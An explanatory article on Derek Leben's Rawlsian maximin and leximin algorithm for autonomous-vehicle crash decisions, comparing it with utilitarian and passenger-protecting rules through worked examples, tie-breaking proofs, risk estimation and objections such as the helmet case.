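# Derek Leben's Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicle crashes

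## Crash dilemmas and what Leben takes from Rawls

Leben's Rawlsian algorithm is a rule for deciding how a self-driving car should act when it can no longer avoid a collision. For each action the car could still take, the algorithm finds the lowest chance of survival anyone would have, then picks the action for which that chance is highest. The philosopher Derek Leben drew the rule from John Rawls's theory of justice and proposed it as an alternative to saving as many people as possible.

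Leben was teaching philosophy at the University of Pittsburgh at Johnstown when he published *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (Leben 2017). In that paper he adopted Rawls's assumption that self-interested people bargaining on fair terms would adopt such a rule, and showed how to compute its choices from estimated chances of survival. In *Ethics for Robots* (Leben 2019), which Routledge published in 2018 with a 2019 copyright date, he also argued for the assumption, on the ground that Rawls's procedure produces cooperation among self-interested creatures where rival moral theories sometimes fail to. He also applied the rule to medical robots and autonomous weapons, and changed how the algorithm breaks ties.

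Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), a blog post that summarises Leben's article in detail, describes a dilemma his rule has to resolve. A car is carrying one passenger down a city street when four pedestrians stumble into the road from behind a parked car. The car cannot stop in time. If it brakes and holds its course, it will almost certainly kill all four. If it swerves, it will hit a solid wall and almost certainly kill the passenger. None of these deaths is certain, and Leben's rule depends on small differences between the chances of survival. If each pedestrian is slightly more likely to survive being hit than the passenger is to survive hitting the wall, the rule keeps the car on course toward the four.

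Leben bases his general definition of such a dilemma on how these cars plan. The software predicts where nearby objects will go, with less certainty the further ahead it predicts, so a moving object's possible positions spread out like the cone on a hurricane map. Leben calls part of that spread the object's "danger cone". A path that enters it makes a collision likely but not yet inevitable. A moral dilemma arises when every available action takes the car's predicted path into the danger cone of some other object. Leben leaves the exact threshold open and says that it doesn't matter for his purposes, though it affects how often dilemmas occur, from fairly often with wide cones to almost never with narrow ones.

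### Whether the dilemma ever arises

Engineers tend to say that crash dilemmas don't matter in practice. Leben quotes Andrew Chatham, the principal engineer on Google's driverless-car project, who said in 2016 that the team had never met a moral dilemma on the road. He also quotes Christoph von Hugo, a safety manager at Mercedes-Benz, who said that 99 percent of the company's engineering work goes into preventing these situations. Leben agrees that brake failures and unseen obstacles, which are common in philosophers' examples, are very unlikely in a car with redundant emergency systems and long-range sensors. But he expects dilemmas to arise when people and other vehicles behave unexpectedly.

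Leben first replies that Google's cars had then covered 1.4 million miles with one minor collision, while Americans drove about 3 trillion miles in 2014 and had around 30,000 fatal crashes, or one per 100 million miles. Cars ten times safer than that would still have some 3,000 fatal crashes a year in the United States alone.

The driverless figures in that comparison are now badly out of date. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its cars had 0.01 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, against 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. That is about three such crashes, where average drivers would have had about 58. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found a smaller but still large advantage. Over about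 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. Waymo's competitors do not publish their mileage, so nobody can work out comparable rates for them.

There is less evidence on deaths. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. Leben estimated that Google needed another 99 million miles without a fatal crash to demonstrate the same safety as human drivers. That was optimistic, because a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would complete 100 million miles without a fatal crash more than a third of the time. The death rate for human drivers has hardly changed. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026), the U.S. Department of Transportation estimates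 36,640 deaths for 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million miles. Potter, in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*, reports a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026.

Leben's argument from large numbers is therefore weaker, but it still has some force. Americans drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles a year, which at Waymo's rate would still produce around 30,000 serious crashes, although that rate is based on three events in a handful of cities and can't be extrapolated with much confidence. A bigger problem is that nobody knows in what share of these crashes the car had any choice about whom to endanger, and Leben admits that data on this are hard to find. Waymo notes that at its scale pedestrians suddenly appearing from behind parked cars "happen regularly", which is how the swerve case begins. Yet it counts only seven crashes with injured pedestrians, where average drivers would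 have had about 93. Presumably the car could avoid harming anyone in nearly all of those encounters. Dilemmas therefore seem to make up a small fraction of crashes that are already rare, though trillions of miles of driving could still produce some.

The rest of Leben's case depends less on how often such crashes happen. Medical students discuss a patient who refuses a harmless, life-saving treatment for no apparent reason. Few will meet such a patient, but the discussion changes how they deal with ordinary ones. Leben thinks extreme crashes can similarly guide designers in setting the slight adjustments a car makes all day, such as moving a little closer to a wall to keep away from a bus.

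Leben also argues that designers cannot opt out of the question, because any system that avoids collisions already ranks them. An autonomous wheelchair built by Jong Jin Park and Benjamin Kuipers at the University of Michigan projects around 400 possible paths, estimates which will probably end in a collision, and revises its route up to five times a second. If such a machine's software scores every obstacle alike, its designers have in effect decided that hitting a person is no worse than hitting a post. This is the hardest of Leben's arguments to rebut, since it would hold even if no car ever met a true dilemma, but it doesn't support his ranking over anyone else's.

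Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, defends the study of crash dilemmas while granting, for the sake of argument, that cars will never encounter one. He discusses "trolley cases", named after Philippa Foot's story of a driver whose brakes have failed and who can either kill five workmen on one track or steer onto another and kill one. A trolley case has two possible actions with certain outcomes, and the interests of the people affected conflict. Keeling compares these cases to the ideal gas law, which accurately describes how many real gases behave even though no real gas consists of sizeless particles in perfectly elastic collisions. He argues that trolley cases likewise isolate the features that make an act right or wrong.

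In one of Leben's examples, a motorcyclist is skidding toward a crowd on the pavement. The car can brake and let the crowd die, or it can accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing the rider but leaving the crowd unharmed. Braking seems permissible even though it leads to more deaths, so the amount of harm cannot be the only thing that matters.

The analogy is imperfect because physicists can measure how far a real gas departs from the law, but nobody can measure how far a verdict about an imaginary crash departs from the right answer in a real one. Keeling claims only a "not unreasonable hope" that the verdicts carry over. The motorcyclist case is also awkward for Leben, whose rule uses only chances of survival as inputs. The rule leaves something out if it matters whether a car kills people or merely lets them die.

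The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids object that trolley cases assume known outcomes, whereas real crashes involve risk. Keeling replies that a car weighing risks still needs some scale of better and worse outcomes, and that trolley cases help to settle that scale. Leben hardly needs this reply, because his rule already uses probabilities.

Johannes Himmelreich's objection is a bigger problem for Leben. Himmelreich argues that a car moving slowly enough to make a meaningful choice is unlikely to be in a dilemma, and that a car moving fast enough to be in one is unlikely to have the control to choose. Leben's most useful evidence against this is a 2008 accident in Clearwater, Florida, in which a car hydroplaned on a wet street and killed a 72-year-old man who was sheltering from the rain at a bus stop. Leben suggests that a computer might have been unable to brake but still able to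 swerve, at some risk to a driver protected by a seatbelt and airbags. He says this would depend on the time and grip available, so the accident shows only that partial control is possible in principle.

### The borrowed theory

The central device of Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) is the original position, an imagined situation in which people choose shared rules without knowing who they will be once the rules apply. Four people about to share a house do something similar when they set the rent for each room before drawing lots for the rooms. Nobody wants to overprice the worst room, because anyone might end up in it. Leben values the original position because the people in it remain self-interested, yet their interests coincide, since they don't know the facts that would otherwise put them in conflict. He calls the resulting moral theory Contractarianism, which holds that right actions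 are those that self-interested people would accept from the original position.

The veil of ignorance hides those facts. The housemates' lottery hides only which room each person will get, while Rawls's veil hides everything that sets one person apart from another, including age, ethnicity, religion, politics and career plans. A housemate writing the noise rule behind the veil would not know whether she was the drummer or the light sleeper. She would still know what people have in common, such as the need for sleep, and how each possible rule would affect each person in the house. In a crash, the person behind the veil knows everyone's chance of survival on every path but not whether she is the passenger or one of the pedestrians.

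People behind the veil of ignorance need a measure of how well off each person would be, but they cannot use their own tastes because the veil hides them. Rawls uses primary goods, the things everyone needs whatever else they want. Leben lists life, health, opportunity and essential resources. A television is not on the list because many people have no use for one, whereas a starving person can pursue hardly any goal. For car crashes, Leben narrows the list to health and measures it by the probability of survival, partly because large databases of collision deaths already exist.

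Maximin, short for "maximise the minimum", is the rule of choosing the action whose lowest payoff is highest. A payoff is the number assigned to one person under one action. Suppose the housemates are choosing between two noise rules. Under the first they would sleep nine, eight, eight and four hours a night, and under the second seven, seven, seven and six. The lowest payoff is four hours under the first rule and six under the second, so maximin favours the second. Rawls thought that people in the original position would reason this way because any of them could turn out to be the worst off.

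Rawls developed these ideas for the basic institutions of a society. He asked how a state should distribute rights, opportunities and wealth, and allowed inequalities of wealth only to the extent that they make the poorest people better off than they would otherwise be. Leben sets the politics aside and applies the same ideas to individual decisions, particularly those that machines may take over from people. Extending them from constitutions to split-second manoeuvres needs a separate defence.

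### The rules it competes with

The main rival is the utilitarian rule, which picks the action with the highest total payoff. For the housemates, it reverses the result and picks the first noise rule, which gives 29 hours of sleep in total, over the second, which gives 27. In a crash, where the payoffs are chances of survival, it picks the action with the most expected survivors. In the swerve case, it sends the car into the wall because one probable death is better than four.

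The other alternative is to protect the passenger. Von Hugo appeared to endorse this policy at a Paris motor show in 2016, when he advised to "save the one in the car", and newspapers criticized it. Part of his reasoning was that if the car can be sure only that it can prevent one death, preventing that death should come first. Philosophical Disquisitions calls this policy a "Randian algorithm", after the novelist Ayn Rand, who defended selfishness as a virtue.

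Leben distinguishes the three rules using a path that hits a cyclist, where the risk of harm is 10 for the car's passenger and 80 for the cyclist. Lower scores are better. The utilitarian rule adds the risks, giving the path a score of 90. Leben's rule counts only the risk to the worst-off person, which gives 80, and the passenger-first rule counts only the passenger's risk, which gives 10. In ordinary traffic, all three would have the car brake and steer toward open space. They can lead to different choices when every path puts someone at risk and the car has to compare the scores.

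## How the algorithm turns survival chances into a choice

When every path puts someone at risk, the car needs a number for each person on each path and a rule for comparing the numbers. In chapter 5 of *Ethics for Robots*, Leben models the procedure on a chess program, which maps the possible moves, gives each resulting position a value and then applies a rule to pick a move. He calls the moral version an "ethics engine". For a car facing a collision, it works like this:

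1. List the people whom the car's actions could affect.
2. List the actions the car can still take.
3. Estimate each person's chance of survival under each action.
4. Find the lowest of those chances for each action.
5. Choose the action whose lowest chance is highest.

Leben illustrates the last two steps with two actions, A1 and A2, and four people, P1 to P4. The payoffs are in abstract units, and higher is better.

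| Action | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | Lowest | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 5 | 2 | 9 | 8 | 2 | 24 |
| A2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 18 |

Maximin picks A2 because its lowest payoff is 3, while A1's is 2. Maximin chooses it even though three of the four people would do better under A1 and the total payoff would be six units higher. The rule compares the lowest payoff under each action, regardless of who receives it. Here, that person is P2 under A1 and P4 under A2.

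Leben's list of those affected can include animals, but they count only when no human stands to lose anything. If avoiding a deer puts the passenger at any risk, the car treats the deer as a physical object.

Leben's general procedure also has a consent step, in which the machine checks its ranking against people's own preferences. He leaves this step out for car crashes because the car has no time to ask, whereas a medical robot usually has time to ask a patient. But a passenger could state a preference before setting off, and Leben's reasons for respecting consent would seem to apply if she had told the car to put her own safety last.

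### Breaking ties

The five steps do not produce a choice when two actions have the same lowest payoff. Leben sets the shared minimum aside and compares the remaining payoffs, so (3, 6) beats (3, 5). If two actions have the same payoffs in a different order, such as (8, 6, 3) and (3, 8, 6), every comparison ties and the car chooses at random.

The next step is less obvious when the tied minimum occurs more than once. Maximin+ removes every payoff equal to that minimum, while leximin removes only one from each action. Leben shows the difference with A1 = (3, −8, −8) and A2 = (−8, 2, 8), which both have a minimum of −8. Maximin+ removes all the −8s and selects A1, because its remaining payoff of 3 is higher than A2's lowest remaining payoff of 2. Leximin removes one −8 from each action and selects A2, because A1 still has a −8 while A2's lowest remaining payoff is 2.

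The same difference determines the result in the standard trolley case. Suppose that without intervention, five people lose 99 units each and a sixth loses nothing, while with intervention, the sixth loses 99 units and the five lose nothing. Maximin+ removes all the losses at once, which leaves only zeros on both sides, so it chooses at random. Leximin removes one loss from each side, which leaves four losses for doing nothing and none for intervening, so it saves the five.

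Leben says in his book that his earlier paper endorsed Maximin+, and Philosophical Disquisitions describes the 2017 rule the same way. Keeling reads the 2017 rule as already leximin. The passage he quotes fits either rule, because it says only that people in the original position would go on to consider the next-lowest payoffs. But Keeling also notes that leximin, given full information, would save the greater number where Leben's car chooses at random, and Maximin+ explains that random choice better.

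Leben changed his mind because of cases like (1, 2, 2) against (1, 1, 2). The first is a Pareto improvement on the second, meaning at least one person is better off and nobody is worse off. Maximin+ removes the 1s, which leaves 2 as the lowest payoff on each side. It then removes the 2s and ends up indifferent between the two options. Leben says he missed the problem because he had mostly been thinking about two-person cases.

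The flaw is worse than his example suggests. If the last payoff in both actions is 3 instead, the payoffs are (1, 2, 3) and (1, 1, 3). After Maximin+ removes the 1s, the lowest payoff is 2 in the first action and 3 in the second, so it selects the second, even though that makes one person worse off and nobody better off.

Leben proves that leximin never picks an action when a Pareto improvement on it is available. Leximin sorts the payoffs under each action from lowest to highest, then compares the two lists place by place until they differ. If action A is a Pareto improvement on action B, A's payoff is at least as high as B's at every place. The lists must differ somewhere because somebody does better under A, so leximin picks A at the first difference.

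The proof omits a step that is easy to fill in, since sorting may put different people at the same place in the two lists. None of the people with the three lowest payoffs under A does better under B, so at least three of B's payoffs are no higher than A's third-lowest. B's third-lowest payoff therefore cannot be higher than A's. The same reasoning works at every place in the list.

Leben took the name "leximin" from computational game theory, where he thought nobody had connected the rule with Rawls. Welfare economists had done so by 1976, when Amartya Sen and Peter Hammond both discussed such rules in papers on Rawls. Leximin also makes the number of people matter, but only among equal payoffs. Whether the veil of ignorance permits even that is a separate question.

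The choice of tie-breaking rule hardly matters for a real car, because measured probabilities almost never tie exactly. If the one person would have a 1.0 percent chance of surviving a collision and each of the five would have a 1.1 percent chance, the car hits the five under either rule. Designers could create ties by rounding, but then the rounding could determine who gets hit. For example, rounding to the nearest 5 percent would turn chances of 7.4 and 7.6 percent into 5 and 10 percent.

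### Estimating the risk to each person

In chapter 6, Leben replaces survival chances with the "h-value", an estimate from 0 to 1 of the risk of harm to one person in one possible collision. He treats death as the extreme end of the scale, so an h-value is roughly a probability of dying. Unlike with survival chances, higher numbers are worse, so the car finds the highest h-value on each path and takes the path where that value is lowest.

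The h-value depends on the relative speed of the two colliding objects, the angle between them, and the person's protection, age and size. Two vehicles meeting head-on at 30 mph and 20 mph have a relative speed of 50 mph. Pedestrians have less protection than people in vehicles. If the sensors cannot detect someone's age or size, the software assumes the average. Each person gets a separate h-value, so a car with one passenger produces one if it hits a wall, two if it hits a pedestrian, and four if it hits a vehicle with three people inside.

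An h-value measures how bad a collision would be if it happened. The car must combine this with the probability of the collision, but Leben doesn't give a formula. The obvious method is to multiply them. A 90 percent chance of a collision with an h-value of 0.2 would score 0.18, slightly worse than a 20 percent chance of one with an h-value of 0.8, which would score 0.16. The car would then be averaging over each person's possible outcomes and using maximin's worst-case rule only to compare people.

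If crash databases showed that one in a hundred people of similar age and size survived a given kind of impact, the car would assign a 1 percent chance of survival. Pickering and Burnham (2022), in *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making*, show how far engineers can get with such estimates. They simulate a car that must hit either pedestrians or a rigid barrier. The car starts at 20 metres per second with 10 metres left to brake, and hits at about 17 metres per second. They name pedestrian age, vehicle size and impact speed as the main influences on a pedestrian's injuries, but hold age and vehicle size fixed to keep the model simple.

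Comparing pedestrians with passengers is harder. Pickering and Burnham judge the danger to pedestrians by impact speed and the danger to occupants by how far the front of the car would crumple, and they count anything over 0.59 metres as high risk. They then have to convert the speed and the length into scores on a common scale. Their car uses these scores to minimise total harm. A maximin car would need the same conversion, and its choice could depend on a difference of a few percentage points in survival chances.

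The cited crash data can't support that much precision. In a British study of 108 crashes involving pedestrians, 11 percent of injuries at impact speeds of 50 to 60 km/h were fatal, but 85 percent of the crashes happened below 50 km/h, leaving about sixteen at higher speeds. Larger databases would help, though each added factor, such as age or angle, divides the cases into smaller groups.

### Which facts the car may use

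Leben lets the car use facts about people only if they affect the distribution of primary goods, which in a crash means survival. Most of these facts are physical, such as age, sex, size, bodily health and whether a person is inside a vehicle. He bars social facts, which depend on a person's relations to others. These include race, religion, nationality, occupation, class and political attitudes. He would enforce the ban by keeping such facts out of the software rather than by regulating its decisions.

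Leben argues partly on statistical grounds that people within any social group vary too much for membership to be a good guide to an individual. But the same reasoning counts against using age, since 70-year-olds differ a great deal in how well they would withstand a crash. Class might also help to predict survival if poorer people are in worse health. His case therefore depends mainly on his argument from respect. He thinks judging people by their social group is demeaning even when the prediction is correct, because it treats them as interchangeable. Age and size, he says, are features of the individual.

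Leben uses this distinction to attack the Moral Machine, an online game that MIT researchers released in 2016. Players decide whom a self-driving car should kill, and the game describes some of the possible victims as doctors, athletes, criminals or homeless people. In one scenario, a car with failed brakes can swerve into a homeless person, a criminal and a man, or go straight into two women and a female executive. Leben says the game tests players' prejudices rather than their moral judgment, and he compares it to asking whether they would sacrifice three gay women to save a Muslim.

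That is a strong objection to programming cars from the results, but a weaker one to the game as a survey, because its stated purpose was to gather people's opinions, and a researcher can record a prejudice without endorsing it. The game also describes some characters as overweight. Leben's own car may take body size into account too, but only to estimate someone's chance of survival, never as a reason to value that person less.

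### Final states and losses

In the 2017 version, the payoff is each person's final chance of survival. In Philosophical Disquisitions' account of the swerve case, being hit lowers a pedestrian's chance from 0.99 to 0.05, and the algorithm uses only the 0.05 in its comparison. In chapter 4 of the book, Leben argues that the payoff should be the change from the prior state to the expected state.

If everyone starts with the same chance of survival, as people on an ordinary street roughly do, the two methods agree. They can disagree when someone is already in danger. Suppose a car must hit one of two people. The first is healthy and starts with a 0.99 chance of survival. The second has serious injuries from an earlier crash and starts with a 0.60 chance.

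| Action | First person | Second person | Lowest final chance | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the first | 0.99 to 0.30 | stays at 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Hit the second | stays at 0.99 | 0.60 to 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The car should hit the first person if it compares final survival chances, because 0.30 is better than 0.20. If it compares how much each person's chances would fall, it should hit the second, who would lose less but was worse off to begin with.

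In Leben's example, one person has 90 units of health and five others have 5 each. One action would put everyone at 30. The other would raise the first person to 99 and the others to 10. Judged only by final states, the first action is better because its minimum is 30 rather than 10. Leben chooses the second because the first would take 60 units from the healthy person, and he thinks it is wrong to make one person worse off to improve others' condition. He adds that people behind the veil of ignorance could know the prior distribution and would care about gains and losses.

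They might well care, but this fits badly with the case for maximin. A person worried about turning out to be the worst off would choose a guaranteed 30 over the risk of a 10. Counting changes instead protects whoever has the most to lose, in this example the healthiest person. The utilitarian rule avoids this problem because subtracting everyone's starting point lowers every action's total by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same.

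Counting changes in survival chances does help Leben with the motorcyclist skidding toward a crowd. If the crowd's prior chance of survival already reflects the approaching motorcycle, braking doesn't lower it, whereas accelerating would eliminate the rider's chance. Under the rule, the car then brakes, as most people would. But the same reasoning would cause trouble in the swerve case. If the pedestrians' prior chance already reflected the approaching car, staying on course wouldn't lower it, and the car would never swerve. To avoid this, the prior state would have to include dangers from elsewhere but exclude those the car itself creates. That is close to the distinction between killing and letting die, which the survival figures were supposed to make unnecessary.

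The choice between final states and changes also affects an optional refinement, which weights each person's chance of survival by their remaining years of healthy life. In Leben's example, a person with a 0.5 chance of survival and 30 healthy years left scores 15, while a person with a 0.8 chance and 5 years left scores 4. He thinks a self-interested person behind the veil would favour saving whoever has more healthy years ahead.

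If the algorithm compares final states, the weighting has the opposite effect. Suppose those are their chances if hit, and that whoever the car misses is sure to survive. Hitting the first person leaves the two with 15 and 5 expected years, and hitting the second leaves them with 30 and 4. The lowest figure is higher in the first case, so the car hits the person with more years to lose and the poorer chance of surviving. Someone with few years left will usually have the lowest figure whatever the car does, so maximin protects that person. If the algorithm compares changes instead, the first person would lose 15 expected years if hit and the second only one, so the car hits the second.

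Leben is wary of the refinement. He thinks it comes dangerously close to weighing people by their social value, and he expects public outrage. It would also require the car to know everyone's state of health. Philosophical Disquisitions suggests that people could carry devices that transmit this information, but warns of significant social drawbacks.

### The harm field

Leximin picks one action, but a car that constantly adjusts its course also needs a measure of how much worse one path is than another. Leben proposes a "harm field", a map that assigns a level of danger to every point around the car. He explains it with a marble on a rubber sheet. Pulling the sheet down at the destination draws the marble toward it, and pulling the sheet up at obstacles makes the marble roll around them. The height of each bump represents the risk of death to the worst-off person in a collision with that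 obstacle. The car follows the slope downward, keeping farther from the higher bumps.

Each bump records only that one number, so leximin's tie-break is lost. A collision that gives one person an 80 percent risk of death produces the same bump as a collision that gives five people an 80 percent risk each. If two paths both put one person at 80 percent, and a second person faces 10 percent on one path and 70 percent on the other, the field treats the paths as equally dangerous, even though the first is a Pareto improvement over the second. Leben adopted leximin to rule out this indifference. To preserve the tie-break, the car would have to store all the h-values for each path and compare them whenever the highest ones matched.

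Adding the two fields together creates another difficulty, because a strong enough pull toward the destination can cancel out a bump. Leben accepts this. He thinks acting morally is almost always in people's interest, but that selfish motives can outweigh moral ones in rare cases, and the field works the same way. For a car, someone has to decide how much danger is acceptable to avoid a given delay, and maximin provides no rule for this.

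### Leben's later work

The switch to leximin appears to be Leben's last major change to the crash rule. In 2022 he contributed a chapter on discrimination in algorithmic trolley problems to an Oxford University Press collection on the ethics of autonomous vehicles. His next book, *AI Fairness* (2025), again draws on Rawls but is about software used to make decisions in areas such as loans, housing and employment.

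Miller's *In AI Fairness, Derek Leben Proposes a Theory of Algorithmic Justice* lists autonomy, equal treatment and equal impact among the new theory's core principles. Systems must reach a minimum level of accuracy, avoid using irrelevant attributes and provide equal opportunity. The rule against irrelevant attributes resembles the crash algorithm's ban on social facts, but Miller describes no counterpart to maximin. Measures of fairness often conflict, and companies have to decide which to use, whereas the crash algorithm applies a single rule to every case.

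## How its choices differ from those of a utilitarian car

In the swerve case, maximin keeps the car on course toward four pedestrians, while the utilitarian rule swerves to save them. John Danaher, who writes Philosophical Disquisitions, gives each pedestrian a 0.05 chance of survival if the car stays on course and a 0.99 chance if it swerves. The passenger has a 0.99 chance if the car stays on course and a 0.01 chance if it swerves.

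| Action | Passenger | Each pedestrian | Lowest chance | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on course | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.19 |
| Swerve | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 3.97 |

The maximin car stays on course because the lowest chance of survival is 0.05 if it does and 0.01 if it swerves. The utilitarian car swerves because the expected number of survivors is 3.97 if it does and 1.19 if it stays on course. The maximin choice raises the lowest chance of survival by four percentage points but results in 2.78 fewer expected survivors.

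Danaher then swaps the two low figures, so that a pedestrian has a 0.01 chance of surviving if hit and the passenger has a 0.05 chance if the car hits the wall. A maximin car now swerves. The utilitarian car still swerves, since that gives 4.01 expected survivors rather than 1.03.

The difference in expected survivors between the two rules grows with the number of pedestrians. With N pedestrians and the original figures, staying on course gives 0.99 + 0.05N expected survivors and swerving gives 0.01 + 0.99N, so swerving gains 0.94N − 0.98. For one pedestrian the gain is −0.04, so the utilitarian car stays on course. For two it is 0.90, so the car swerves when there are two or more. The maximin car never swerves, because the lowest chance of survival is 0.05 if it stays on course and 0.01 if it swerves, however many pedestrians there are. With a hundred pedestrians, staying on course results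 in about 93 fewer expected survivors than swerving.

The disagreement also does not depend on both figures being so low. If the passenger still has a 0.01 chance of surviving a crash into the wall, the utilitarian car hits the four pedestrians only if each has a better than 0.745 chance of surviving, while a car using maximin hits them if each has a chance above 0.01.

Maximin can favor pedestrians over passengers, despite what these figures suggest, because seat belts and airbags usually make the people inside a car safer than a pedestrian it hits. Suppose a car with four occupants can hit either a pedestrian, who would have a 0.05 chance of survival, or a wall, which would leave each occupant with a 0.70 chance. Maximin selects the wall. The utilitarian car hits the pedestrian because that gives 4.01 expected survivors instead of 3.79. Maximin looks better here, since no occupant faces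 a risk close to the pedestrian's.

According to Philosophical Disquisitions, Leben has two replies to the complaint that his car would kill too many people in the original example. First, the choice seems less strange to someone who really imagines being behind the veil of ignorance, though the economist John Harsanyi argued that people there would choose the utilitarian rule. Second, every moral rule has counterintuitive results if a machine follows it consistently.

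The second reply is true, since a utilitarian car would accelerate into the motorcyclist to save the crowd, and most people would object to that too. But a defender of any rule could say the same, including a manufacturer that always saves its customers. Rules should be judged by how bad their results are, and there is no limit to the number of deaths maximin could allow. Applying the rule consistently may also make things worse, since a fleet of cars would make the same choice every time.

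In a note in his book, Leben grants that the same suffering is worse when many people endure it than when one person does. This fits leximin, which saves the greater number in exact ties. It is hard to see why the number of pedestrians should decide those cases but not matter when the chances differ very slightly.

### Protecting the passenger, or drawing lots

A car that always protects its passenger stays on course in both versions of the example. It makes the same choice as maximin in the first version only because the passenger is the worst-placed person there. Besides von Hugo, Leben quotes another Mercedes representative who suggested this policy in 2016. David McCarthy, a company spokesman in Australia, said that if someone jumps in front of a car, the technology can only reduce the speed of impact, and that the vehicle's design protects the people inside.

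Manufacturers have a commercial reason to avoid utilitarian algorithms. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan found in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015) that people were reluctant to buy utilitarian cars, especially when they imagined family members riding in one. They also disapproved of regulations requiring utilitarian algorithms and said they would be less likely to buy a self-driving car under such rules. Buyers would have the same reason to avoid a maximin car, which would drive a full car into a wall to protect one pedestrian.

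The business ethicist Tobey Scharding rejects both protecting passengers and counting lives as the basis for crash decisions. In a 2021 article, Scharding argues that killing a smaller group only because it is smaller disrespects the humanity of the people in it. Scharding instead proposes an algorithm that recognises everyone's interests, which would probably kill fewer people but would not choose by numbers alone.

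A weighted lottery is one way to get that result. The car would pick one of the five people at random and take the path that protects that person. It would swerve 80 percent of the time, and an average of 3.41 people would survive, compared with 1.19 under maximin and 3.97 under the utilitarian rule. The passenger would have about a 0.21 chance of survival instead of 0.01.

Lotteries also raise a problem for Leben's own rule. If the car swerved at random 49 percent of the time, everyone would have about a 0.51 chance of survival before the draw. That is about ten times the minimum of 0.05 under maximin, so a self-interested person who wanted the highest minimum would seem to prefer the lottery. Leben lets the car choose at random only when the payoffs match exactly. He could say that only the chances after the draw matter, but he would need to explain why, since his payoffs are themselves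 chances.

### The helmet objection

A car that compares survival chances will tend to hit whoever is better protected. Leben quotes Jesse Kirkpatrick, a motorcyclist, who complained in *Slate* that such cars would penalise riders for wearing helmets, which reduce fatalities by 22 to 42 percent. *Algorithmic decision-making in AVs* (2019) raises the same concern about utilitarian cars.

If the car must hit one of two riders, maximin and the utilitarian rule both choose the one wearing a helmet. Suppose a bareheaded rider has a 0.20 chance of surviving a collision, and a helmet cuts the risk of death by a quarter, raising the chance of survival to 0.40. Hitting the helmeted rider then gives both a higher minimum chance of survival and more expected survivors. The rules can disagree when the groups differ in size. If the car must hit either two helmeted riders or one bareheaded rider, and anyone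 it avoids has a 0.99 chance of surviving, the utilitarian car hits the one, because that leaves 2.18 expected survivors rather than 1.79. Maximin hits the two, and would hit any number of helmeted riders to spare the one without.

Leben splits Kirkpatrick's objection into a practical complaint and a moral one. The practical complaint is that riders will stop wearing helmets, which Leben calls silly. Ordinary crashes are so much more common than dilemmas that a helmet is far more likely to save its wearer than to cause a car to steer into them. He compares it to a seat belt, which occasionally injures someone but is still worth wearing.

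The figures above support him. In an ordinary crash, a helmet adds 0.20 to the rider's chance of survival. In a dilemma involving another helmeted rider, the payoffs match, so the car chooses at random and each rider has about a 0.70 chance of survival. If one rider goes without a helmet, that rider's chance rises to 0.99 because the car always hits the other. Taking the helmet off would improve the rider's overall chance of survival only if more than about 40 percent of the rider's serious crashes were dilemmas of this kind.

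However, this answer fits badly with Leben's claim that a car's ranking of collisions also guides the small adjustments it makes all day. If cars routinely pass a little closer to riders with helmets, then wearing a helmet is a disadvantage outside dilemmas too. The disadvantage is probably small, but the rarity of dilemmas doesn't show that.

The moral objection is that people should not bear more risk because they took precautions. Leben answers that words like "target" and "punish" misdescribe the algorithm, because punishment depends on intention. If a driver's brakes fail and he runs over a terrorist, he has not punished the terrorist. Similarly, the algorithm is designed only to make the lowest chance of survival as high as possible, not to harm the helmeted rider.

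That settles whether "punish" is the right word, but it doesn't answer the complaint. Unlike a driver whose brakes fail, designers choose the rule in advance and know which riders it will disadvantage. A policy can be unfair even if nobody means any harm by it. Leben would bar cars from using class or occupation even where these correctly predict survival, though designers who used them wouldn't be trying to hurt anyone either.

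Leben also says that if leximin is the best rule from the original position, its results are fair by definition. Whether it is fair to hit the helmeted rider then depends entirely on whether people in that position would choose leximin. They might hesitate, since any of them could be the careful rider.

A better defence for Leben is that ignoring helmets also harms someone. If a car chose between the two riders at random, it would hit the bareheaded one half the time, and on average 0.1 fewer people would survive than if it always hit the helmeted one. A car that always hit the helmeted rider would be using the helmet only to estimate who is likely to die, without judging who deserves death.

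### What the simulations have tested

Leben suggested comparing the rules in a simulation of millions of interactions, with varying speeds and numbers of objects, but he did not run it. He predicted that a utilitarian car would have fewer collisions overall, while a contractarian car might have fewer fatal ones and less of the worst damage.

Maximin could make fatal collisions rarer, as Leben predicts, and still cause more deaths, because one collision can kill several people. Suppose one path would hit a person with a 0.50 risk of death, and another would hit two people with a 0.27 risk each. A car using maximin would hit the two. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them dies is about 0.47, so fatal collisions would be slightly rarer than if the car hit the one. But expected deaths would rise from 0.50 to 0.54. If the risk estimates are accurate, no rule can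 produce fewer expected deaths in a single decision than the utilitarian rule, which minimises them.

Engineers have since designed planners that include something like Leben's rule. *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023) sets out a contractarian method based on a 2020 proposal. The car plans normally until every available action leads to a collision. It then estimates each road user's expected harm by multiplying a collision's severity by its probability. Severity depends on how abruptly the person's speed would change and how vulnerable that type of road user is.

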